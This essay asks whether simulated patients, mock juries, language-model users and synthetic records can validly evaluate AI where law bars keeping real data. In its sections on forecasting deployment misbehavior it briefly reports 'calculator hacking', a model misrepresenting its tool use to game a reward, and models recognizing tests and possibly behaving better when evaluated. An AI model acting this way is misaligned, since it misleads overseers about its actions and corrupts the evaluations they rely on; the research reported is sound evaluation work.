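# Can simulated data validly evaluate AI where real data cannot be kept?

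## What is simulated deployment data, and why is it used where real data cannot be kept?

Simulated deployment data is test material that resembles what an AI system would meet in use. It includes written scripts, encounters between actors and clinicians, conversations in which a language model plays the user, and artificial medical records. A simulated test is an evaluation that runs an AI on this material. Developers in any field may prefer simulated tests because they are cheap and quick and put nobody at risk. Clinics, therapists and courts often have the further reason that the law, or a promise to the people involved, stops them from recording, keeping or sharing what those people say.

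An ambient scribe is a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows a general practice to delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary, and keep only the summary. The guidance also includes sample wording for patients, in which the clinician promises to delete the recording after checking the notes. If a practice uses that wording and three months later wants to compare its scribe with a rival product, it has no recordings of those consultations to run the rival on. It still has the finished notes, but they don't show what the scribe left out.

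NHS England lets a practice keep recordings for longer if it needs them to monitor the scribe's safety and accuracy. But the guidance covers only the use of scribes in individual care, not research or the development of new AI products. So a practice could probably keep some recordings to check the scribe it already has, though it would have to tell patients. A lasting test set for other people's products would need a different legal basis.

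Testers therefore tend to make up the consultations. *A comparative analysis of AI scribes* compared notes from commercial scribes with human-written ones on simulated general practice consultations. The telehealth company Included Health, whose scribe is the subject of *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025), compared transcription vendors on PriMock57, a public set of 57 mock patient visits with audio, human transcripts and expert-written notes. The company also had 130,000 real notes drafted by its scribe, each paired with the clinician's edited version. Those pairs show what clinicians changed, but they don't reveal a symptom that the scribe left out and the clinician failed to add. The full transcript of a mock visit would include that symptom, so testers could detect the omission.

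### Four restrictions, four remedies

"We can't use the real data" covers at least four situations, and simulation is the only way out of just one of them.

The strictest limit is a ban on recording. Section 1508 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to record a federal grand or trial jury while it deliberates or votes, punishable by a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The same penalty applies to an outsider who uses any device to listen to or observe the jury, so streaming the discussion to an AI that stores nothing would seem to be illegal too. The only exception is for jurors' own notes.

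In the 1950s the Chicago Jury Project, a University of Chicago research program, recorded deliberations in five civil cases in a federal court in Wichita. According to the encyclopedia entry *Chicago Jury Project*, the judge and the lawyers had agreed, but nobody told the jurors. The attorney general publicly censured the project, a Senate committee held a hearing, and state legislatures passed bans. Congress added the federal ban, section 1508, in 1956. Researchers turned to mock juries, groups of people who hear an invented or re-enacted trial and deliberate on it. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries published from 1955 to 1999 and found that 136 had used mock juries. The rest relied mostly on archived verdicts and interviews with former jurors, which provide outcomes and memories but not the discussion itself. Section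 1508 covers only federal courts, and Devine and colleagues report that most states, but not all, have bans of their own. A tester might therefore find real deliberations in a state that allows recording, but nobody can lawfully record new federal deliberations to test an AI meant to model or assist federal juries.

A duty to delete is less restrictive. The English practice has its recordings for a while, so it can run the AI on them, score the output before deleting them, and keep the score. But when the vendor ships a new version, the practice can't test it on last month's consultations to see whether the AI got worse.

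Other data can be kept for years but cannot leave a secure system. In February 2025, the European Union adopted a regulation that creates the European Health Data Space, a common system for reusing health records. Under Article 73, a researcher with a permit works on the records inside a secure processing environment, a computer system that only named people can access. An official body checks each download request and releases only non-personal data, such as anonymized statistics. A permit can last ten years and be extended once, but the data must be deleted within six months of its expiry. These rules apply from 26 March 2029. A developer could run the AI inside the secure environment and take out only its scores. This has its own difficulties, but real cases are available in principle, so a developer who simulates them anyway does so for convenience.

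The last restriction limits what the data may be used for. Someone may lawfully hold the data on their own servers but be allowed to use it for little besides care or the case at hand. The US privacy rules under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, treat psychotherapy notes this way. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization is required* (2020), a clinic needs the patient's authorization for any use of the notes, with a short list of exceptions. The therapist who wrote them may use them for treatment, and the clinic may use them to train students and practitioners in counseling or to defend itself if the patient sues. A few other exceptions cover matters such as oversight of the therapist. None of the exceptions appears to cover testing software. According to *FAQ 546* from the US health department (HHS), even another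 provider treating the same patient generally needs the authorization.

The protected category is narrower than its name suggests, however. The legal definition, reproduced on the law firm Bricker Graydon's page *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, covers a mental health professional's notes on what people said in a counseling session, and only if the professional keeps them apart from the rest of the medical record. It excludes summaries of diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan and progress. The special protection therefore applies to the record of what was said, which is what a tester of therapy AI most wants.

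Illinois goes further on therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows a licensed therapist who records or transcribes a session to use AI to prepare the client's records only after telling the client in writing about the AI and its specific purpose, and getting consent. Clicking to accept general terms of use doesn't count as consent. The act also forbids therapists to let an AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, even if the client consents. Testers therefore cannot run a supervised trial of a therapy chatbot with a licensed therapist's clients in Illinois, and need stand-ins for those clients.

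Litigation has a similar rule. In England and Wales, rule 31.22 of *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* allows a party who receives a document through disclosure (the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial) to use it only for those proceedings. This limit ends if the document comes up at a public hearing, if the court gives permission, or if both the disclosing party and the document's owner agree. Even after a public hearing, a judge can still restrict the document's use. A law firm with thousands of such documents therefore can't simply reuse them to test how well an AI would review documents in the next case.

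When data can be used only for certain purposes, evaluators can ask the patient, the owner or the court for permission to use it in testing. Permission is slow to collect, and the people who grant it may differ from those who refuse, so a test set of consenting clients may not represent all clients.

### The stand-ins

Where the tester does simulate, the main choices are these, from the nearest to real people to the furthest.

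| Stand-in | Who writes the facts | Who produces the behavior | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted encounter | A clinician or researcher, as a detailed case | A person trained in the part, often opposite a real clinician | The real condition, and any history beyond the case |
| Paid role-player | A researcher, as a brief or a mock trial | An ordinary person, reacting more or less as they would | Real stakes |
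| Simulated user | A researcher, or a profile built from health records | A language model under instructions | Any human being on the other side |
| Synthetic record | A statistical model fitted to real records | Nobody | The encounter that produced the record |
| Written script | An author | The same author, in advance | Every reply the author didn't write |

The best-known acted encounter uses a standardized patient, a person trained to portray the same patient consistently to many clinicians, so that differences in the results come from the clinician or the AI. Role-players get less preparation and act more like themselves. Mock jurors are the most-studied role-players, though not all of them were paid. Devine and colleagues found that most were students or local people eligible for jury service. Before 1985 they usually read the trial on paper; later studies mostly used audio or video.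 A typical study gave them 30 minutes to reach a verdict, and at least one gave them only one minute. Mock jurors argue with one another, which no script can reproduce, but their verdicts have no consequences for a real defendant.

A simulated user is a language model that plays a patient, client or customer in conversation with the AI under test. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) used simulated patients to test a decision aid for choosing antidepressants. Their medical profiles were derived from patterns in the health records of 58,446 people with major depression. When the decision aid asked a question, the language model picked the relevant facts from its profile and reworded them to suit the patient's level of health literacy, so that "individual psychotherapy" might become "talked to someone." Other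 settings made the patient cooperative, distracted or adversarial. Over 500 conversations, the decision aid ranked the right medical concept first 81.9% of the time for simulated patients with proficient health literacy and 47.6% for those with limited literacy.

This is a useful warning that the decision aid is sensitive to wording. It would be hard to get from real patients, because no real patient can describe the same illness at several levels of literacy. The size of the gap in a clinic depends on whether people with limited health literacy talk the way the simulator does. In the paper's accuracy check, the simulator expressed 96.6% of its medical concepts accurately, but that check doesn't show whether real patients talk that way, because it compares the simulator with its own profile.

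Synthetic records leave out the conversation. One common method is the generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces artificial records and another tries to tell them from real ones, until the fakes become hard to spot. An older program, Synthea, generates medical histories from explicit rules, and Shawon and colleagues note that its output reflects population-level distributions and not individual patients. Both methods can supply tests for an AI that reads charts, but not for one that holds conversations.

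The table is ordered by how real the behavior is, and ordering it by how real the facts are could reverse it. An actor is a real person but may be playing an invented case, while a simulated patient may have a medical history based on thousands of real ones, even though no real person is speaking. Whether realistic behavior or realistic facts matter more depends on what the AI does.

All five also tend to leave out the systems around the AI. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that its developers tried on simulated customers before real ones. A batch of 100 conversations took under ten minutes and exposed failures in how the agent called its software tools. But the developers had replaced every tool that changes something, such as an account, with a mock that returned plausible answers, so they did not test delays, side effects or the behavior of the real back-end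 systems. A hospital's booking system or a court's filing system would raise the same problem.

### Fixed material and live conversation

Some AI systems can't affect their own input. A scan stays the same whatever the software outputs, and a consultation stays the same whatever an AI scribe writes, unless the clinician starts talking differently to help the scribe. Fixed material is enough to test these systems, because a tester can play one recording to ten products and compare the results. An acted consultation becomes fixed material once someone records it, so 57 mock visits can be used to test any number of scribes.

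What a person says next in a conversation with a chatbot depends on the chatbot's reply. Let $h$ be the conversation so far, $a$ the AI's reply and $u$ the person's next message, which comes from a distribution $p(u \mid h, a)$. A transcript contains only one $u$ at each turn, the person's response to the reply the old AI gave. If the new AI asks about chest pain where the old one asked about sleep, the transcript doesn't show how the person would have answered.

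A partly simulated method keeps a real conversation up to some point and has the new AI write only the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million stored conversations, a resource that a clinic lacks. They cut off real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model after a user's message, had the candidate model answer, and counted misbehavior in the answers. After release, they compared the forecast with real traffic. Among misbehaviors whose real rate had changed at least 1.5-fold, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts on the same categories. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, on a form of gaming the training reward called calculator hacking. They traced most of their largest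 errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, and comparatively little to the use of conversations with an older model.

The paper describes this as a single-turn approximation that may miss how users and the model adapt to each other, though simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. This is decent evidence that fixed openings can work well for estimating how often a single reply contains undesired behavior. However, the success of a medical intake or therapy session depends on what the AI asks over many turns. The method also needs conversation logs, and even OpenAI excluded Temporary Chats and its enterprise customers' conversations.

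Without logs, or where the whole exchange matters, an actor, a role-player or a simulated user has to supply $u$. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical AI, shows the usual design. Only the simulated patient has the complete case record, so the AI under test must ask questions to reach a diagnosis. The record is fixed and a separate setting controls the patient's manner, so the correct diagnosis is the same whether the patient is terse or talkative. The record also limits what the simulated patient can truthfully disclose. Real patients can answer questions that no case-writer thought of, but the benchmark gives an AI no credit for asking such questions, even good ones.

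## What would make a simulated test valid?

Suppose an AI intake assistant correctly diagnoses 75% of simulated patients. That score has criterion validity if it predicts the share of real patients the assistant would diagnose correctly. Psychologists who study testing call this real outcome the criterion. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies criterion validity to AI and describes two ways to check it. A tester can compare the score with a later outcome, such as the AI's performance after release (predictive validity), or with an already validated assessment under the same conditions (concurrent validity).

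They also quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." So whether a patient simulator is valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. The 75% might be good evidence that this assistant beats a rival but poor evidence that three in four real patients would get the right diagnosis.

The criterion can also omit something that matters or be influenced by something irrelevant. Both can happen when a clinic tests a scribe against signed-off notes. The notes can share the scribe's omissions, and if the clinician started from the scribe's draft, they are partly the scribe's own work.

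### Realism and prediction

Much of the method for checking simulators against reality comes from robotics, where real trials are slow but usually legal. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) argued that researchers should judge a simulator mainly by whether the system that performs better in simulation also performs better in reality. They scanned a lab room in 3D, loaded the scan into the Habitat simulator, and ran nine navigation models along the same routes in the real room and the simulated one. The real runs took about 40 hours and the simulated ones under a minute.

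With the settings of a 2019 public competition, success in simulation had a correlation of only 0.18 with success on the real robot (1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none). Nearly every model was almost perfect in simulation, while real success rates varied widely. One cause was that the virtual robot slid along walls when it hit them, which the models had learned to use to take shortcuts, while the real robot stopped. The researchers tried different settings, and with sliding turned off the correlation rose to 0.844, although the simulated room looked exactly the same.

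In the best settings, the virtual robot also moved with perfect precision, which no real robot does. Adding a published model of motor noise didn't improve the predictions, perhaps because it didn't fit this robot. But deleting 5% of the triangles that made up the scanned room cut the correlation by 23%, so some realism did matter. It would have been hard to guess in advance which details mattered.

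If a simulated patient answers every question truthfully the first time, an AI that races through a checklist will score well, however natural the patient's sentences sound. Cleaning up the test material doesn't solve this. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that, for commonsense tests of language models, better annotation doesn't by itself establish criterion validity. It also asks whether a test adds anything to what general capability scores already predict. It would be sensible to ask the same of an expensive patient simulator.

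### Four uses of a score

A tester may want to know a system's real success rate, which of several systems is best, how a system fails, or whether it works equally well for different groups of people. A simulated test needs separate evidence that it is valid for each of these questions.

#### Estimating the real success rate

To show that a simulated test is valid, its predicted rates must be compared with real ones and be close enough for the decision at hand. A high correlation isn't enough, because predictions that were all exactly half the real rates would still correlate perfectly with them. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) used generated video to test eight versions of a robot controller. The simulation ranked them in roughly the right order but underestimated how often they succeeded.

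A simulation's estimates should also be more accurate than a simple guess. In the OpenAI study of stored conversations, Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates of misbehavior, on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, so it was mostly useful for detecting change.

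The same test can also give good estimates for some behaviors and bad ones for others. Sheahan and Carroll (2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*) replaced OpenAI's private conversations with WildChat, a public set of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. On average, the estimates were within about a factor of three of the real rates. But for six categories tied to tool use and longer tasks, which are rare in WildChat, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

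#### Ranking systems

Ranking is less demanding, because an error that affects every system equally leaves the order intact. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built a set of simulated scenes called SIMPLER with only this aim. They also proposed a measure that counts serious ranking mistakes more heavily than trivial ones. Suppose three controllers succeed 80%, 78% and 40% of the time on a real robot. A simulator that swaps the top two and a simulator that swaps the bottom two get the same score, 0.5, on Spearman's rank correlation, a standard measure of agreement between two orderings. But swapping the top two could cost a buyer 2 points of success, and swapping the bottom two could cost 38. The mean maximum rank violation is

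$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}|R_i-R_j|,$$

where $N$ is the number of systems, $R_i$ is the real success rate of system $i$, and $j$ runs over the systems that the simulation puts in the wrong order relative to $i$. If there are none, the term is zero. Swapping the top two gives 0.013, and swapping the bottom two gives 0.253.

Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between results in SIMPLER and on real robots over about 1,500 trials. Later results are more mixed. *AutoEval* (2025) reports that one controller usually succeeded at putting an eggplant in a sink on the real robot but did very poorly at it in SIMPLER. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five newer controllers in three simulators and on a real robot. SIMPLER's rank correlation with reality averaged 0.40, and the best simulator's averaged 0.70.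 Another simulator, VLA-Arena, ranked the controllers in the same order as the real robot when the instructions varied, but its rank correlation was zero when the lighting or image quality varied. The tasks and robot differed from those Li and colleagues used, so this isn't a failed replication. I read it as a reason to recheck a simulator for each new set of systems and conditions.

A bank can limit the damage from a wrong ranking by testing the configuration it selects on real customers. *Screen Before You Serve* describes how Nubank tried 29 configurations of its service agent on simulated customers and then ran a live experiment with the one it selected. The share of sessions that customers finished without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points. This is good evidence for the selected configuration but weaker evidence for the ranking, because configurations that failed the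 simulation weren't tested live, and one of them may have been better.

#### Finding failures

A test for finding failures needs someone to confirm that the failures also happen outside the simulation, but it doesn't need a realistic mix of cases. The Gemini Robotics Team searched for unsafe behavior in generated scenes. In one, the robot touched a person's hand while grabbing a block, and in another it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

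Finding no failures is much weaker evidence. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, even if the simulation is otherwise perfect.

A test can be good at finding a failure and still estimate its rate badly. In calculator hacking, the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues underestimated the rate of this behavior 21-fold for GPT-5.4, but it is the one new kind of misbehavior that their audit would have caught before the release of GPT-5.1.

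#### Comparing groups of people

A simulated test can get the average right and still understate a difference between groups. Suppose an AI succeeds with 80% of fluent English speakers and 60% of learners, in equal numbers. If the simulated learners speak too well and the simulated fluent speakers don't speak quite well enough, the test might give 72% and 68%. The average is 70% either way, but the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 4.

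This seems to happen in practice. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a finding by Chen (2026) that simulated customers differ less between groups than real customers do. A simulator could also exaggerate group differences, as the antidepressant study's would if it overstated the effects of limited health literacy. To check a comparison between groups, a tester needs real results for each group, which takes more real cases than checking the average.

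### Splitting the gap

A simulated score can differ from the real one because the test contains a different mix of cases, or because the AI does better or worse on the same kind of case. The two parts add up to the whole gap:

$$\text{gap}=\sum_k (p_{\text{sim},k}-p_{\text{real},k})\,s_{\text{sim},k}+\sum_k p_{\text{real},k}\,(s_{\text{sim},k}-s_{\text{real},k})$$

The index $k$ is a kind of case, such as easy or hard. Cases of kind $k$ make up a share $p_{\text{sim},k}$ of the test and $p_{\text{real},k}$ of real cases, and the AI's success rates on them are $s_{\text{sim},k}$ in the test and $s_{\text{real},k}$ in reality. The gap is the simulated score minus the real one. The first sum is the part of the gap that comes from differences in case mix, and the second is the part that comes from differences in how the person or the AI behaves within each kind of case.

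Economists have long used a split of this form, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to explain differences between groups (*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, 2024). *"Who experiences large model decay and why?"* (2025) starts from the same two terms to explain why a model's performance changes between settings.

Take a test with these numbers:

| Kind of case | Share of test | Share of real cases | Success in test | Real success |
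|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 30% | 90% | 80% |
| Hard | 50% | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| All cases | 100% | 100% | 75% | 52% |

The test overstates success by 23 points. Reweighting the simulated results to the real mix lowers the score to 69% (0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60), so case mix accounts for 6 points. The other 17 come from behavior, with 3 from the easy cases (0.3 × 10) and 14 from the hard ones (0.7 × 20). Reweighting can't remove those 17 points because it still uses the simulated success rates.

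For the 6 points, the tester needs only the real proportions, which a clinic may be able to release as statistics even when it can't release any conversations. For the 17 points, somebody has to score the AI on real cases, but a few of these can correct much of the error in a large simulated test.

The two parts of the error can also offset each other. If this tester had used only hard cases, the test would have scored 60%, which is 8 points too high. It would look more accurate, but the behavior error would still be 17 points, partly offset by a case-mix error of 9 points in the other direction.

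The split also depends on how the cases are categorized. If the real "hard" cases are harder than the simulated ones, dividing them into more categories would attribute some of the 17 points to case mix, which reweighting could correct. But reweighting can't account for a kind of case that the test lacks, because there is no simulated success rate to reweight. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) handles this by comparing behavior only on cases that both settings share.

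Williams and colleagues measured something close to these two parts for GPT-5.4. They had the model answer conversations from both its own deployment and an earlier model's, which let them separate the effect of using older conversations from the effect of the test environment. With a perfect environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

An AI can behave differently if it recognizes a test. The same researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of runs from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. If a model is more careful when it recognizes a test, it will do better in the test than in real use on the same cases.

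### How many systems are enough?

Researchers usually check a ranking by computing a correlation across systems, with each system counting as one data point. If eight AI scribes take both a simulated and a real test, and their scores on the two tests correlate at 0.7, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.94, so the simulated test could be nearly perfect or useless.

The usual calculation converts the correlation $r$ to $z=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which is 0.867 here. The standard error of $z$ is $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, where $n$ is the number of systems, so it is 0.447 for eight. The values 1.96 standard errors below and above $z$ are −0.009 and 1.744, and converting these back to correlations gives the interval. The tester would need about 41 systems for the lower end to reach 0.5.

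Running more conversations per scribe makes each data point more precise but doesn't add more data points. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) ran 3,876 trials but compared simulated and real rankings for only five versions of robot controllers. The rankings agreed on 8 of the 10 pairs, and a random order would do at least that well about 12% of the time. Nubank's developers report a high correlation between simulated and real scores across four versions of their agent. With four versions, even a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to almost 1.

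Kadian and colleagues' correlation of 0.844 across nine models has an interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.97. Even that interval is probably too optimistic, because they used the same nine models to pick the best of 22 combinations of settings. Their result is still convincing because they could see the virtual robots sliding along the walls.

The correlation also depends on which systems are tested. Li and colleagues point out that when systems perform about equally well, small random differences can change it drastically. Including one terrible system can make a mediocre simulator look good. A hospital choosing between two decent scribes should want evidence from scribes of similar quality.

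### When the "real" reference is staged

The real robot in Kadian and colleagues' study drove around a lab room with cardboard obstacles. The researchers thought this setup was good enough to test the simulator but advised against using it to measure navigation performance. Other studies compare their simulators with something further from reality. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports that a learned simulator ranked eight robot controllers in the same order as LIBERO, with an average error of 2.8 points. LIBERO is itself a simulator, so this is good evidence that PrimeSim can replace it, but not that either one predicts what a real robot will do.

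*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) describes the same problem for AI benchmarks generally: researchers have properly validated few, if any, so a new one can only be compared with others that may be invalid. In medicine, the equivalent would be to validate a simulated user against a standardized patient. If the scores agree, the language model can probably replace the actor. Whether the actor predicts results with real patients is a separate matter, and two good correlations don't guarantee a third. If the simulated scores have a correlation of $a$ with the staged ones, and the staged scores a correlation of $b$ with the real ones, then the correlation between simulated and real scores can be as low as

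$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

If the correlation is 0.7 for each link, the correlation across both could be as low as −0.02. If it is 0.9 for each, the minimum is 0.62, so a staged reference can be useful if both links are strong and someone has measured the second one.

Two artificial tests may also agree because they share a flaw, or because both measure something more general than intended. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from several companies by their misbehavior on WildChat and compared the order with published results from Petri, a tool that generates synthetic conversations to test for severe misbehavior. Across 11 models the rank correlation was 0.973. When they compared WildChat with real use, for OpenAI models only and one category at a time, the correlation averaged 0.57. The two figures cover different models and measures, so they aren't strictly comparable. Sheahan and Carroll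 suggest that WildChat and Petri may both be measuring general quality and ordinary safety failures, in which case we can learn little about severe failures from their agreement.

Checking a simulated test against real people doesn't necessarily make it valid. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with humans on benchmark tasks and found the simulated users unreliable, partly because their scores were miscalibrated. But the humans were pursuing goals that someone else wrote, so even if the two groups' results had agreed, they wouldn't have shown how the AI does with customers who have their own money at stake.

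Where the law forbids recording, a tester may still find a real outcome to check against. It is illegal to record a federal jury's deliberations, but the court announces the verdict. A therapist may be unable to share what a client said, but the clinic knows whether the client came back. These outcomes are crude, and a tester may need permission to use them, but if a simulated test can't predict even these, it shouldn't get much credit for matching an actor.

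## How well do actors stand in for real patients?

Anyone who checks a simulated user against a standardized patient (an actor playing a patient) needs to know how far to trust the actor. Medical researchers have sent such actors to doctors for decades and compared the results with exams, hypothetical cases, medical records and observers' notes. Nearly all of this evidence is about human clinicians, but much of it concerns how the test was run, so it is useful for testing AI too.

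### How an actor's visit works

Sylvia, Xue and colleagues sent actors to 274 clinics and hospitals in rural China to find out how doctors there handle suspected tuberculosis (*Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, 2017). They first wrote the case with Chinese tuberculosis experts. The actor complains of a fever and a cough that isn't getting better, and mentions night sweats, weight loss and the length of the illness only if the doctor asks. Such scripts also fix the answers to other likely questions, such as whether the patient smokes (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients*, 2019).

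*Simulated patients and their reality* points out that if doctors misdiagnose real patients, researchers have no record of what those patients needed. When an actor plays the patient, researchers know the right answer before the visit because the case is written in advance.

The researchers then need a checklist. *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?* (Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues, 1991) took its checklist from Dutch national standards, which sort a doctor's possible actions into obligatory, intermediate (harmless but not essential) and superfluous. For a tension headache, asking where it hurts is obligatory, measuring blood pressure is intermediate, and ordering laboratory tests is superfluous.

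The Chinese study trained 21 local people as actors for two weeks. To check that actors report accurately, Rethans and colleagues compared the actors' checklists with those a panel of doctors completed for the same consultations. Kappa was 0.8 to 1.0, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Actors must also be consistent with one another. In the Chinese study, differences between actors explained only 7% of the variation in whether doctors managed the case correctly.

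The Chinese doctors had agreed that an actor would visit unannounced within the next six months. The actor arrived as a walk-in patient, paid the usual fee, bought whatever the doctor prescribed, and answered a structured questionnaire afterwards. The researchers used a hidden recorder to check the actor's memory. They could keep the recordings because the "patient" worked for them and the doctor had consented, which makes the method attractive wherever researchers cannot use real consultations.

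### Announced exams and unannounced visits

Most tests of AI with actors resemble an exam more than an unannounced visit. Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE, for example, faced patient actors in an arranged study. Rethans and colleagues measured how much this difference in setting matters for doctors. Actors with four common complaints visited 34 Dutch general practitioners unannounced. Five months later, the same doctors saw the same four cases, played by different actors, at a medical school. There, the researchers told the doctors to do their best and not to worry about time.

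| Average per doctor, four cases together | Unannounced visits | Announced exam |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory actions (of 68) | 37.1 | 49.1 |
| Intermediate actions (of 29) | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Superfluous actions | 9.1 | 20.3 |
| All actions | 54.7 | 81.8 |
| Minutes | 38.7 | 55.6 |

The doctors took 49% more actions in the exam, but 11 of the 27 extra actions were superfluous. They seem to have become more thorough but not much more selective.

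If every doctor scored higher in the exam than in practice by the same amount, the exam would still rank them correctly. But the correlation between doctors' total scores in the exam and in practice was −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.37 to 0.30. With only four cases per doctor, random variation between cases would pull the correlation toward zero, so the true relationship may be stronger. Even so, it would be hard to justify choosing a doctor based on this exam.

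Rethans and colleagues concluded that exams can predict practice if the score accounts for efficiency and time. Their measure, the share of a doctor's actions that were obligatory divided by the length of the consultations, had a correlation of 0.45 between exam and practice. However, the correlation was 0.49 for consultation time alone and 0.08 for the share of obligatory actions alone, so the exam mainly predicted how quickly a doctor works.

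### Knowing and doing

The tuberculosis studies make a similar comparison for a single decision. A few weeks after the actors' visits, Sylvia and colleagues sent interviewers to the village and township doctors with the same case. One interviewer openly played the patient, and the doctors were to proceed as they would with a real one. In this exercise, 81% managed the patient correctly, which meant ordering a chest X-ray or a sputum test or referring the patient elsewhere. About 36% of village and township doctors had done so with the unannounced actors.

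Daniels and colleagues found a difference of 47 percentage points in China when counting only X-rays and sputum tests. In a similar study in Delhi, it was 62 points. Researchers call this difference the know-do gap.

Lack of time doesn't seem to explain it in China. Doctors spent 10 to 12 minutes with each actor, and on average no more than about one other patient was waiting. Equipment may explain a little. Township centers with a working X-ray service managed 46% of actors correctly and those without one managed 28%, but any doctor could have referred the patient.

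Money probably helps explain why doctors treat actors differently from hypothetical patients, at least when prescribing. The Chinese doctors prescribed antibiotics 24 percentage points less often in the hypothetical case than to actors. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Currie and colleagues in which actors pretended to have a viral sore throat, which antibiotics can't cure. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 85% of visits when the actor planned to buy any medicine from the hospital, where doctors shared in the profits, but in 14% when the actor planned to buy it elsewhere. A hypothetical case involves no medicine sales, so it can't be used to measure this effect.

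Sylvia and colleagues write that every comparison of hypothetical cases with actors has found a know-do gap. But *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a review by Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues (2009), includes an American study that found the opposite. Twenty primary care physicians performed 76% of the recommended actions with unannounced actors and 71% on written versions of the same cases. The American score averages many actions per case and the Chinese one counts a single decision, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, the differences run in opposite directions, so a tester can't correct a score on hypothetical cases by subtracting a standard amount.

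The Chinese result also matters for AI that advises doctors. If 81% of doctors already know what to do about suspected tuberculosis, an AI that gives the right answer can fill a gap in knowledge for only the other 19%. Failing to act on what they know is a bigger problem than not knowing. A timely reminder from the AI might help with that too, but a test of whether its advice is correct wouldn't measure this benefit.

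### Replacing the actor with software

Actors are expensive, so Zeng, Cai and colleagues (2022) tried to replace them with software in *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments*. Unannounced actors visited primary care providers in seven Chinese cities. Only 80 of the 268 providers agreed to work through the same case on a phone or computer at least a week later, and they produced 146 matched pairs of scores.

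The researchers used the concordance correlation coefficient, which is lower than an ordinary correlation when one test gives systematically higher scores than the other:

$$\rho_c=\frac{2\,r\,s_x s_y}{s_x^2+s_y^2+(\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary correlation, $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their averages. A value of 1 means every provider got the same score on both tests. The result was 0.37 for taking a medical history, 0.27 for physical examination, 0.22 for treatment and −0.03 for ordering tests. Agreement on the diagnosis was also low, with a weighted kappa of 0.32.

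The coefficient for ordering tests is low because providers' scores with actors were almost unrelated to their scores with the software, not just because the software was easier. Average scores were 0.25 with actors and 0.43 with the software, and both standard deviations were 0.27. If the two sets of scores had been perfectly correlated ($r=1$), the coefficient would have been 0.82 despite the difference in averages.

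Zeng and colleagues suggest that the know-do gap and the design of the software may explain the disagreement. The software displayed every possible physical examination, and the providers performed 34% of the necessary ones, compared with 11% when they examined actors. They could also pick common laboratory tests directly, and they ordered 57% of the necessary tests, compared with 18% with actors. But they had to search by keyword to ask about the patient's history, and there they did worse than with actors (13% against 19%). The design therefore looks important, because the menus seem to have reminded providers of things they wouldn't otherwise have thought of.

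The study used menu-driven software rather than a language model, so it is weak evidence of how well a modern simulated user would do. The effect of menus probably carries over to AI, though. An AI that picks the right test from a list may not suggest it in an open conversation.

### Do actors get the same care as real patients?

All of these comparisons treat the unannounced actor as the ground truth. In *A comparison of resident performance on real and simulated patients*, Norman, Tugwell and Feightner complained that medical educators were increasingly using simulated patients without adequately checking them against real patients with similar problems. The later reviews don't really fill this gap. Hrisos and colleagues examined 15 reports, but they used actors, observers and recordings as the standard for judging medical records, patients' reports and clinicians' own accounts.

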